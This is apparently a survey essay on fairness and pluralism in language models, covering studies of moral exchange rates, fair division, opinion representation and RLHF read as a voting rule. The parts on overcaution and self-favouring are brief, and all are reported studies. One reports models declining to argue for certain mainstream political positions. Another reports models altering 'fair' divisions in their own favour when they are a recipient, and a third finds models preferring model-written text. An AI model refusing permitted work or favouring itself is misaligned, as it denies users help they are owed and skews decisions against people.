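
In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" every time. When they removed that option, it ranked the countries again. They conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the method.

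That conclusion is too strong, because Mazeika and colleagues do allow for indifference. Models with no clear preference often pick the same letter even when the options are swapped, and the team counts this as an even split. A model that was indifferent between countries should therefore not produce a consistent ranking, even under forced choice. The two results are compatible if GPT-4o endorses equality when that answer is available but breaks ties in a biased way. A hospital could avoid this bias by letting the model report a tie, then settling it by a medical criterion or by lot, as Taurek's lifeguard would.

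The size of the ratios also depends on the model's task. Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities when they translated the questions, reworded them or put them after long passages of computer code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead changed the task. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

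The broad order was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving a life generally ranked above receiving money, for instance. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

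A twofold or threefold shift isn't enough to explain a ratio of ten, but it does make any single ratio a poor description of a model. Some of the ordering may be more stable, since Claude ranked the outcomes about human life in nearly the same order in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.98. Those outcomes differed by region and by whether they averted a death or added a year of life, so Claude's preferences between regions are probably not just noise, though the correlation doesn't show whether those preferences are large.

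The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks people, companies and countries by asking a model questions such as which it trusts more or would rather see gain influence. The rankings don't show how much a model values different people's lives, because someone can distrust a government and still care equally about its citizens. The Center also discards refusals, although a model that objects to ranking people at all might be expected to refuse.

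### Dividing things fairly

Equal consideration doesn't determine who should get what. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates this with two people who value three goods differently. Suppose the people are Yusuf and Peter, and the goods are a piano, a painting and a desk.

| | Piano | Painting | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Yusuf | 45 | 20 | 35 |
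| Value to Peter | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Whoever divides the goods may leave some of them out. Each of these divisions meets a different standard:

| Yusuf gets | Peter gets | Value to Yusuf | Value to Peter | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Piano | 35 | 35 | Equitability |
| Piano | Painting | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Piano | Painting and desk | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Piano and desk | Painting | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

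Equitability minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. Envy-freeness requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. Maximin, which economists associate with John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

The standards conflict even in this small case. Under the equitable division, nobody gets the painting, and both men would be better off under maximin. But under maximin Yusuf would envy Peter, because Yusuf values the painting and desk together at 55 and his own piano at only 45. No division that hands out all three goods is free of envy.

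Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given people in a 2007 study. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In one problem with a single perfectly equal division, 32.6% of people chose it. GPT-4o chose it once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 never did. Another problem also included money to share out, and 55.1% of people used it to make everyone equally well off. GPT-4o did so 8% of the time and Gemini 2%. The models more often gave divisions that were free of envy or wasted nothing.

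The results changed when the models could choose from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Both models seem to favour equal divisions but have trouble finding them on their own. Their explanations support this, since the models often described handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to care about inequality, it minimised inequality in only about 17% of its answers. Newer models that reason at length before answering should find equal divisions more easily. Gemini and Llama almost never chose equality from the menu either, so a failure to search doesn't fully explain why they differ from people.

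It isn't obvious that a model should copy people here. Someone who chooses the equitable division in the table makes both men worse off to make them equal. People also disagreed with each other. Across all ten problems, the most common kind of answer, which was perfectly equal but met none of the other standards, made up only 12.4% of the total.

Making the decision-maker one of the recipients produced a more worrying result for negotiation. This made no significant difference to people's answers but changed every model's. Some of the new answers favoured the model, and others gave up part of its share. A user who asks a model both to negotiate for him and to tell him what would be fair may therefore get a different answer than a mediator would. He would do better to ask about fairness in a separate conversation, without saying which side he is on.

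### Animals and other models

Singer applies equal consideration to every being that can suffer. He holds that a given amount of pain matters as much in a pig as in a person, though this doesn't make their lives equally valuable. Many people reject this view, and models don't have a settled position on it. Trhlik and colleagues' ranking of 50 outcomes included saving 100 dogs, bees or elephants. These animal outcomes moved by an average of 3.1 places between one writing task and another, more than any other kind of outcome. But their value relative to a gain of $1 million varied less than that of human lives. The highest rate was typically 1.58 times the lowest for animals and 1.84 times for humans. Outcomes of similar value can easily swap places, so the rankings may make the models look more erratic about animals than they are.

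Telling a model to consider everyone doesn't settle whether pigs count, just as it doesn't settle whether fetuses do. A model that lectured every user who wanted a pork recipe would press a contested moral view on people who hadn't asked for it. Leaving animals out of a comparison of farming methods would be just as one-sided. It seems reasonable for a model to provide the recipe and to describe the animals' conditions when a question depends on them.

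AI systems are the other disputed case. The questions are whether a model's own wellbeing should count and whether models favour what other models write. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between products, research papers and films using two descriptions, one by a person and one by a model. The models tended to choose whatever a model had described. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents that make economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

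Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed nearly 22,000 of these choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. When GPT-4 had written one of the two product descriptions, the models chose it between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it only 36% of the time. So the models weren't simply picking the text that people preferred. They also didn't clearly favour their own text. A model chose its own text over a human's only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how often all the models chose that text and how often that model chose machine-written text in general. The margin of error included zero, though an effect of three points or less could have gone undetected.

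The models may therefore be responding to a text's style rather than to who wrote it. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher scores to wording that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. This makes it seem less likely that models favor machines as such, but the bias still puts people who write for themselves at a disadvantage. If a company used a model to compare bids, a builder who wrote his own could lose to one who had a chatbot write hers. He could have a chatbot rewrite his bid, but then builders would need a chatbot to compete on equal terms.

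## Whose opinions should a model represent?

A model could give everyone's interests equal weight and still produce answers that few people agree with. Some researchers therefore want a model's answers to represent people's views, roughly as the debates in a parliament do. This requires someone to decide whose views the model should represent.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A chatbot could reflect the views of its users, who rely on its answers but may disagree with their neighbours. It could reflect the views of the city's residents, who vote on such changes and pay for them. A company that serves the whole world might prefer the views of humanity, though about a third of humanity lives in India and China and has no stake in this city's traffic. Transport planners know best what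 happens when a street closes, but their expertise can't settle how to weigh quiet against a shorter drive. The chatbot could also reflect the views of the people who live and trade on these streets, who are the most affected but may oppose a change that would benefit everyone else.

The choice of population matters even when two populations overlap. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second favour some option. A model that reverses these percentages misrepresents both groups but still correctly predicts that half the combined population favours the option.

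### Comparing models with opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It compared the probability that each model gave to each answer with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

To score the comparison, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one set of answers into the other. Suppose that 60% of people choose the first option on a three-point scale, 30% the second and 10% the third, while a model gives these options probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%. To match the people, we have to move 0.3 of the model's probability from the first option to the second, and then 0.1 from the second to the third. The distance W is therefore 0.4. The largest possible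 distance on a scale with N options is N − 1, so the score is:

match = 1 − W / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.4 / 2 = 0.8

The measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" gets a better score than one that answers "not at all".

With the same population, a model would score 0.75 by always choosing the first option or by choosing among the three at random, so a match of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Small differences in the score can therefore matter a lot, and a decent score doesn't show that a model has captured the spread of opinion.

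Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 demographic groups they studied were closer to overall American opinion than any of the models. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been through pretraining, scored 0.772 for similarity to the opinions of very conservative Americans and 0.774 for similarity to those of liberals. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.721. It was closer to liberals than to very conservative Americans, but further than davinci from both groups, largely because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It expressed approval of Joe Biden about 99% of the time, which exaggerates Democrats' support for him.

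All the models represented the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people poorly. OpenAI had reported that hardly any of the workers who rated answers for an earlier model were over 65, which may be part of the reason.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries. They gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from two international surveys and used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

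Telling the model to answer as a Russian brought it closer to Russian opinion overall but also produced stereotypes. It then called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, while only about 31% of Russians do. Asking the questions in Russian didn't bring its answers closer to Russian opinion.

More recent models respond better to a change of language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and several older models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. Translating the questions into Chinese raised the models' average match with Chinese opinion from 0.812 to 0.837. Instructing them in English to answer as Chinese people raised it by about as much, and doing both raised it to 0.859.

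GPT-5 had the highest average match across countries, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. A Chinese company built DeepSeek-R1, but its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion, so a developer's nationality does not seem to predict well whose views its model reflects.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because Liu and colleagues asked each model to state a percentage for every option. A model may correctly estimate how a population divides and still give every user the same answer. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, stated percentages, sampled answers and the probabilities inside a model measure different things.

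### Three kinds of pluralism

A model that reflects disagreement could do so in several ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three, which most later work has adopted. Applied to the question about car-free streets, they give different answers:

| Kind | What the model answers | Commitment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | One answer sets out every reasonable position, such as expanding widely, expanding with exemptions and keeping present access | People should weigh the options for themselves |
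| Distributional pluralism | If residents split 50/30/20 between these positions, the model gives each of them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Each person's opinion should count equally |
| Steerable pluralism | If a user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, the model answers faithfully from that priority | People should be able to use a model on their own terms |

The first kind is named after the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

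Distributional pluralism is an odd goal for a chatbot that answers one person at a time. Someone who asks once would have a one-in-five chance of hearing only the case for leaving the streets as they are, and wouldn't learn that most residents disagree. If the user wants to know what residents think, the model can report the percentages. Matching those percentages across separate answers makes more sense when a researcher uses a model to simulate a population, for example to test a survey before paying to run it. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for such work.

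Overton pluralism suits a question like this better, but its results depend on what counts as a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The two tests can conflict, as acceptance and evidence can in OpenAI's objectivity default. More than a third of Americans tell Gallup that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. This belief passes the second test, though the evidence against it is overwhelming.

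Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the perspective, but a developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. *POW* (2025) examines which political positions models will argue for. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal views. Many would argue for positions further to the liberal left than their own default. The range of positions they would argue for grew with each version of Meta's Llama, reaching about half of the political map in Llama 4.

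A developer can defend a model's refusal to write propaganda for a dictatorship, but it's hard to see a safety reason for a model to refuse to argue for free markets and personal freedom. If the model can't make that argument because it lacks the ability, it needs better training rather than a more permissive policy.

### How much of the range do models cover?

Some researchers think ordinary training already produces Overton pluralism, because longer answers typically include a few different perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes this argument. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how far it is true.

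They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if its holders give the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. The score for one question is:

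coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

On gun control, for example, the team found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (supported by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which gives the same answer about 0.66.

The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 over the 60 questions. Even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models covered it, the score rose only to 0.687. On the weighted version, satisfying only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below that.

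These scores undermine the claim that a long answer is enough, but they probably make the models look narrower than they are. A participant who finds her view in one paragraph out of six may not feel that the answer "mostly" represents her, even if that paragraph is excellent. An answer that gave all six views on guns equal space might therefore satisfy nobody. If so, models may be unable to reach the maximum score of 1, and a model could raise its score by favoring the larger groups' views.

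The method also doesn't test whether a view is reasonable. Every group of participants who voted alike counts as part of the window, so the researchers are measuring how well models cover American opinion. Wu and Bodhwani would pair coverage with a second measure, validity, which is the share of a model's perspectives that people support. Without it, a model could score better by inventing more positions. They also found that none of the studies that met their criteria measured Overton pluralism separately for countries or subgroups.

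The range of views a model covers also depends on what the user has told it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions, and reports that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. If Yusuf mentions that he cycles to work, the model may tell him less about the views of shopkeepers who need deliveries.

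### How training narrows opinion

Training on people's preferences can move a model away from people's opinions, partly because of the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer an answer in favour of car-free streets and 45% prefer one against. A reward model that fits these choices scores the first answer 0.2 higher, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55. If the starting model finds both answers equally likely, the tuned model will favour the first by a factor of exp(0.2β), where β sets how strongly tuning favours higher-scoring answers. With β at 1, the model gives the two answers 55% and 45% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 10, it gives the majority's answer 88% of the time, and with β at 20, 98%.

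Even a perfectly representative panel of raters can produce a one-sided model. Sorensen and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this when they compared base models with their tuned versions on questions from the global surveys. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after tuning.

The training data matters as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows versions of OLMo 3 through later training and reports that the same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that later training amplifies imbalances of opinion already in the training text, and that a model can pass its preferences on to another model that learns from it.

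In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as particular people from 12 countries, then compared the spread of their answers with that of the real answers. The standard deviation of the base Llama 3.1 70B model's answers was 1.22 times the human figure. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the ratio was 0.59, and later stages of training hardly changed it. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

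Ziaei also trained a tuned version directly on survey answers. It was the most accurate model in the study, predicting 57.9% of answers correctly, but it kept only half of the spread in human answers. For Nigeria it kept 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries.

When a model makes one best guess per person, its answers can be expected to vary somewhat less than people's real answers, because unusual answers are seldom the best guess. But when Ziaei instead sampled answers from this model's probabilities, fewer than 4% of them changed. The model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer per person, even though more than 40% of its answers were wrong.

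Training can also favour some countries and ways of speaking. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared small open models before and after tuning. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. Before tuning, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian English. Tuning helped with all three, but most with American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

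The same study found that tuning moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The base version of Llama 2 agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, and the chat version did the reverse. The shifts were only a few percentage points, and there was no similar shift relative to Germany or Australia.

In a study by Ryan and colleagues, one reward model scored nearly every other country below the United States when asked questions such as which country has the best flag. The chatbot trained with it didn't pick up this ranking, perhaps because questions about countries were rare in its training. The researchers conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects outside the training prompts. Testing the chatbot itself is therefore necessary even after auditing the reward model.

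A one-sided default would matter less if users could easily override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they still can after a model is trained to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday decisions. The models trained this way, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, soon took that side by default, even on topics they had not seen in training. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to.

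In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the perspective the user had asked for, rather than refusing to answer. When Dierking and colleagues trained them only to match answers to perspectives, much of the lost ability returned, and the default mostly stayed the same. Real developers train for many aims at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this ability their models have lost. But it suggests that a company could keep a default it considers right and still serve users who reject it.

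### Is representation the right goal?

The most obvious objection is that popularity doesn't make an opinion correct. If most residents believe that closing a street to cars always ruins its shops, a model should tell them what studies of closed streets have found. Pluralists can agree, since Sorensen and colleagues apply Overton pluralism only to questions without an established correct answer. To avoid false balance, they also suggest that the model state how much support or certainty each position has. This works best if the model reports support and certainty separately.

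Survey respondents also often haven't thought their answers through. Pollsters ask them to choose an option within seconds, sometimes on subjects they have never thought about. Since the 1990s, the political scientist James Fishkin has run deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups, then answer again. Many change their minds. A model that matched the first answers would represent opinions that some people would give up after deliberating.

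Pluralists could aim at considered opinions instead, but someone has to organise the deliberation or guess its result. Overton pluralism has an advantage here, because an answer that gives the reasons for each position can help people deliberate. Current measurements do not yet reflect this aim. Poole-Dayan and colleagues derived their set of viewpoints from votes on comments of at most 300 characters.

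A more serious problem is that a model that matches a population's opinions also matches its prejudices. If a fifth of residents distrust Muslims, a distributionally pluralistic model would express distrust in a fifth of its answers about them, including its answers to Yusuf. For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating their scores as a target. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first excluding unreasonable answers and then matching the rest. That would protect Yusuf, but deciding what to exclude requires a moral judgment that no poll can supply. Pluralism is more convincing as a way to handle disagreement within limits that a developer has to defend on other grounds.

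Even a model that gave only reasonable and considered opinions would have no mandate to represent anyone. In 1967, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between standing for people, as a typical sample does, and acting for them, as an elected politician does. Closely matching a population's survey answers shows at most that a model stands for that population. A stranger who agrees with someone about everything still can't vote in their place. Residents can remove a councillor who misrepresents them, but they can't do that to a chatbot.

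Pluralists have a good reply for two of their three ideals. Setting out several positions is not a claim to speak for the people who hold them, any more than a librarian's putting several books on a desk is. When a user asks for an answer from a particular perspective, the user authorises it. There is also still reason to measure whose opinions models reflect, since users may want to know about a model's slant even if it has no mandate.

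Developers could also try to earn a mandate through how they choose whose views count. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the main task is to find fair processes for making this choice. In their own experiment, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's responses, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on different groups' ratings then differed by about three to five percentage points in how toxic or emotionally aware their answers were.

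A fair process would give the model more legitimacy than a company's private choice of raters, but only among the people it included. For example, a process that included only Germans couldn't authorise a model on behalf of Nigerians. How a developer should combine the ratings is a separate question.

The lack of a mandate matters most when an institution consults a model instead of the people concerned. A city council considering car-free streets could ask a chatbot to simulate its residents' answers instead of paying for a public meeting. Even if every simulated answer were accurate, the residents would lose the chance to change the council's mind or to reconsider their own views.

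## How should conflicting preferences be combined in training?

A developer who has decided whose views count still has to train one model on conflicting judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) always resolves the conflict, because the reward model gives each answer a single score even when annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers usually treat conflicting judgements as noisy estimates of a single right answer. That makes sense when annotators compare two proofs and one contains an error. When some annotators prefer blunt answers and others prefer tactful ones, each judgement accurately reports a preference, and the score is the result of a vote among them.

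### Reward learning as an election

Reward models usually turn the difference z between two answers' scores into a probability of preference with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula suits annotators who share the same tastes and sometimes make mistakes. Real annotators have different tastes, and the reward model's input usually contains no information about these differences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from that input "hidden context". They proved that under hidden context, reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting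 rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long summary of the abortion debate. From best to worst, 60% rank them short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short.

| | Beats short | Beats medium | Beats long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
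| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium summary gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the short one. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores imply for each answer equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always implies a higher average, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer.

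Borda count tends to favour compromises that few people strongly object to, which is often what one wants from a chatbot. But the winner can depend on which other answers are in the pool. If the developer leaves out the long summary, which is nobody's favourite, the short one wins by 60 to 40. The short summary also wins if the pool contains four almost identical medium summaries, because each beats the other three only about half the time and so each one's count drops to 58%. Halpern and colleagues think such near-copies are a real risk for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to define "close".

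Removing apparent noise from the data can change the voting rule. Many developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues show that this turns Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The short summary wins both of its contests, so this step would change the result.

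Borda count can also reward dishonesty. Annotators who want the short summary could pretend to like the medium one least. If just over a third of them did so, the medium summary's count would fall below 60% and their favourite would win. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting. Paid annotators seldom care enough to try this, but a campaign group that organised its members to rate a public chatbot's answers on abortion might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that takes the median of several fitted reward models, because a few exaggerated votes move a median less than an average, though this gives little protection against a campaign that recruits half the voters.

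### Three rules for one disagreement

A vote between two answers counts how many people prefer each but gives little information about how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for their studies. If 80% of users lose one point of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain ten, including it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons will still go against including it, so RLHF will train the chatbot to leave it out.

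Even if a developer knew how much everyone cares, it would still have to choose among several defensible ways to combine utilities. Suppose it can train a model to follow one of three policies, or ways of answering, and that group A makes up 60% of the users and group B the other 40%. The weighted average of the two groups' utilities is 0.6·u_A + 0.4·u_B, and the weighted Nash product is u_A^0.6 · u_B^0.4.

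| Policy | Utility to A | Utility to B | Weighted average | Weighted Nash product | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **6.4** | 3.98 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 3.5 | 6.2 | **5.75** | 3.5 |
| Z | 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.79 | **4.5** |

The weighted average favours X. It reflects the utilitarian view that a point of benefit matters equally whoever receives it, so large gains to A can outweigh B's losses. Maximin favours Z because it ranks options only by how the worse-off group fares. Its defenders hold that benefits for people already doing well can't make up for leaving others badly off.

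The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, favours Y. It measures gains in proportion to what people already have, so doubling someone's utility counts the same whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10. A policy that leaves any group with almost nothing scores close to zero. This suits the view that a fair agreement should benefit every party substantially while taking into account what the others lose as a result.

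Y looks like the most reasonable choice here. Moving from X to Y takes two points from each member of A and gives each member of B two and a half. Moving from Y to Z takes three more points from each member of A and gives each member of B only one. But that judgement depends on these numbers, and someone who gives absolute priority to the worse-off group will still prefer Z.

If people always choose the answer they prefer, RLHF favours X, which has a Borda count of 60%, against 50% for Y and 40% for Z. X also has the highest weighted average, but only by coincidence. If Y were worth 4.1 to group B instead of 3.5, Y would have the highest weighted average, but nobody's ranking would change, so RLHF would still favour X.

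The weighted average and maximin assume that a point means the same for A as for B, but economists have long doubted that anyone can compare utilities between people. Doubling all of B's numbers leaves B's preferences unchanged, yet it switches both the weighted average and maximin to Y. The Nash product needs no common unit. It still favours Y, because doubling multiplies all three of its scores by the same factor. However, it depends on where zero lies, and adding ten points to each of B's numbers makes X the winner.

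This is a serious objection to claims of precision, but it doesn't justify giving up on comparisons. A student who misses a grant clearly loses more than one who skims an unwanted paragraph. A developer who counts votes instead of comparing these losses in effect treats them as equal.

### How much can RLHF lose?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility, even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this could cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))), where a larger η makes choices more consistent. If each person makes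 one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (η / 2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

With η at 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. D is then about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 39% of the highest possible average. The proof uses a small minority who care a lot about one answer and a majority who slightly prefer all the others. Because no probability can exceed 100%, a strong preference affects a person's choices less than its strength would warrant. The group sizes can therefore be chosen so that every answer wins half its contests, which makes it impossible to identify from the data the answer the minority needs.

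For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues could prove only that distortion is at most D², which guarantees about 16% of the best average when η is 5. This bound assumes that training can move the model as far as necessary from its starting point. Developers normally limit this movement, and distortion can then grow exponentially with η. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rest, so it may misrank the two answers that the model can realistically give, and training will favour the wrong one.

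These are worst cases, and they depend on comparison data that look very different from the model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later analysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, focuses on this mismatch and studies RLHF with a cap on rewards. It concludes that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers the model tends to produce.

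Another remedy is Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash product except that both are named after John Nash. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat on average. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the trained model gives each of the three answers some of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion never exceeds D, with or without limits on how far training can move the model. But a guarantee about the average doesn't protect a minority. Among the three policies, X beats both others by 60 to 40, so Nash learning would choose X and leave group B with one point.

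### Tests for a voting rule

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers another way to judge these methods. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes using it to decide who should give feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. Social choice theorists often start from axioms, conditions that any acceptable voting rule should meet, and then check which rules meet them.

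Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, then a gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a single ranking, and the reward model can express that ranking, then the model produces it.

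Standard reward learning fails both axioms. Ge and colleagues proved this for linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up points for its features, and for a broad family of training objectives that includes Bradley-Terry. The first failure is surprising because Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. It happens because the model must score all answers with the same few numbers. If it can give points only for features such as length and politeness, the points that best fit thousands of disputed pairs may put an undisputed pair in the wrong order.

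The team also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms by modifying Copeland's rule to protect unanimous preferences. It is far from ready for use in ordinary training, because the analysis assumes complete rankings from every annotator and fixed features, whereas developers of large reward models usually train the features as well. The failure is therefore only weak evidence about current chatbots, but it suggests that a voting rule's guarantees may not hold once a reward model has to generalise.

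In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply the same analysis to models that learn from written principles. They treat each principle as a voter, so one voter prefers the more helpful answer and another the less toxic one. If a reward model violates Pareto optimality, it can give an answer a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. More flexible reward models can fail in the same way, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest choosing the comparisons in the training data more carefully, which developers could do without replacing their training methods.

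### Training for the worst-served group

A single reward model trained on everyone's preferences can be much less accurate for some people than for others. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues showed this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

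One method has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups by fitting several reward models, assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, and repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. The second trains the chatbot by maximin, which means finding the group whose reward is lowest at each step and adjusting the chatbot to raise it.

In one test, GPT-4 compared each trained chatbot's answers with the original model's, judging them by each group's preferences in turn. The maximin chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data with a single reward model won 55% and 45%. This comparison overstates the benefit of maximin, because the team seems to have trained the maximin chatbot on groups of equal size. With equal groups, the chatbot trained with a single reward model won 56% and 52%. The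 test used only 50 prompts, so part of the remaining gap may be chance.

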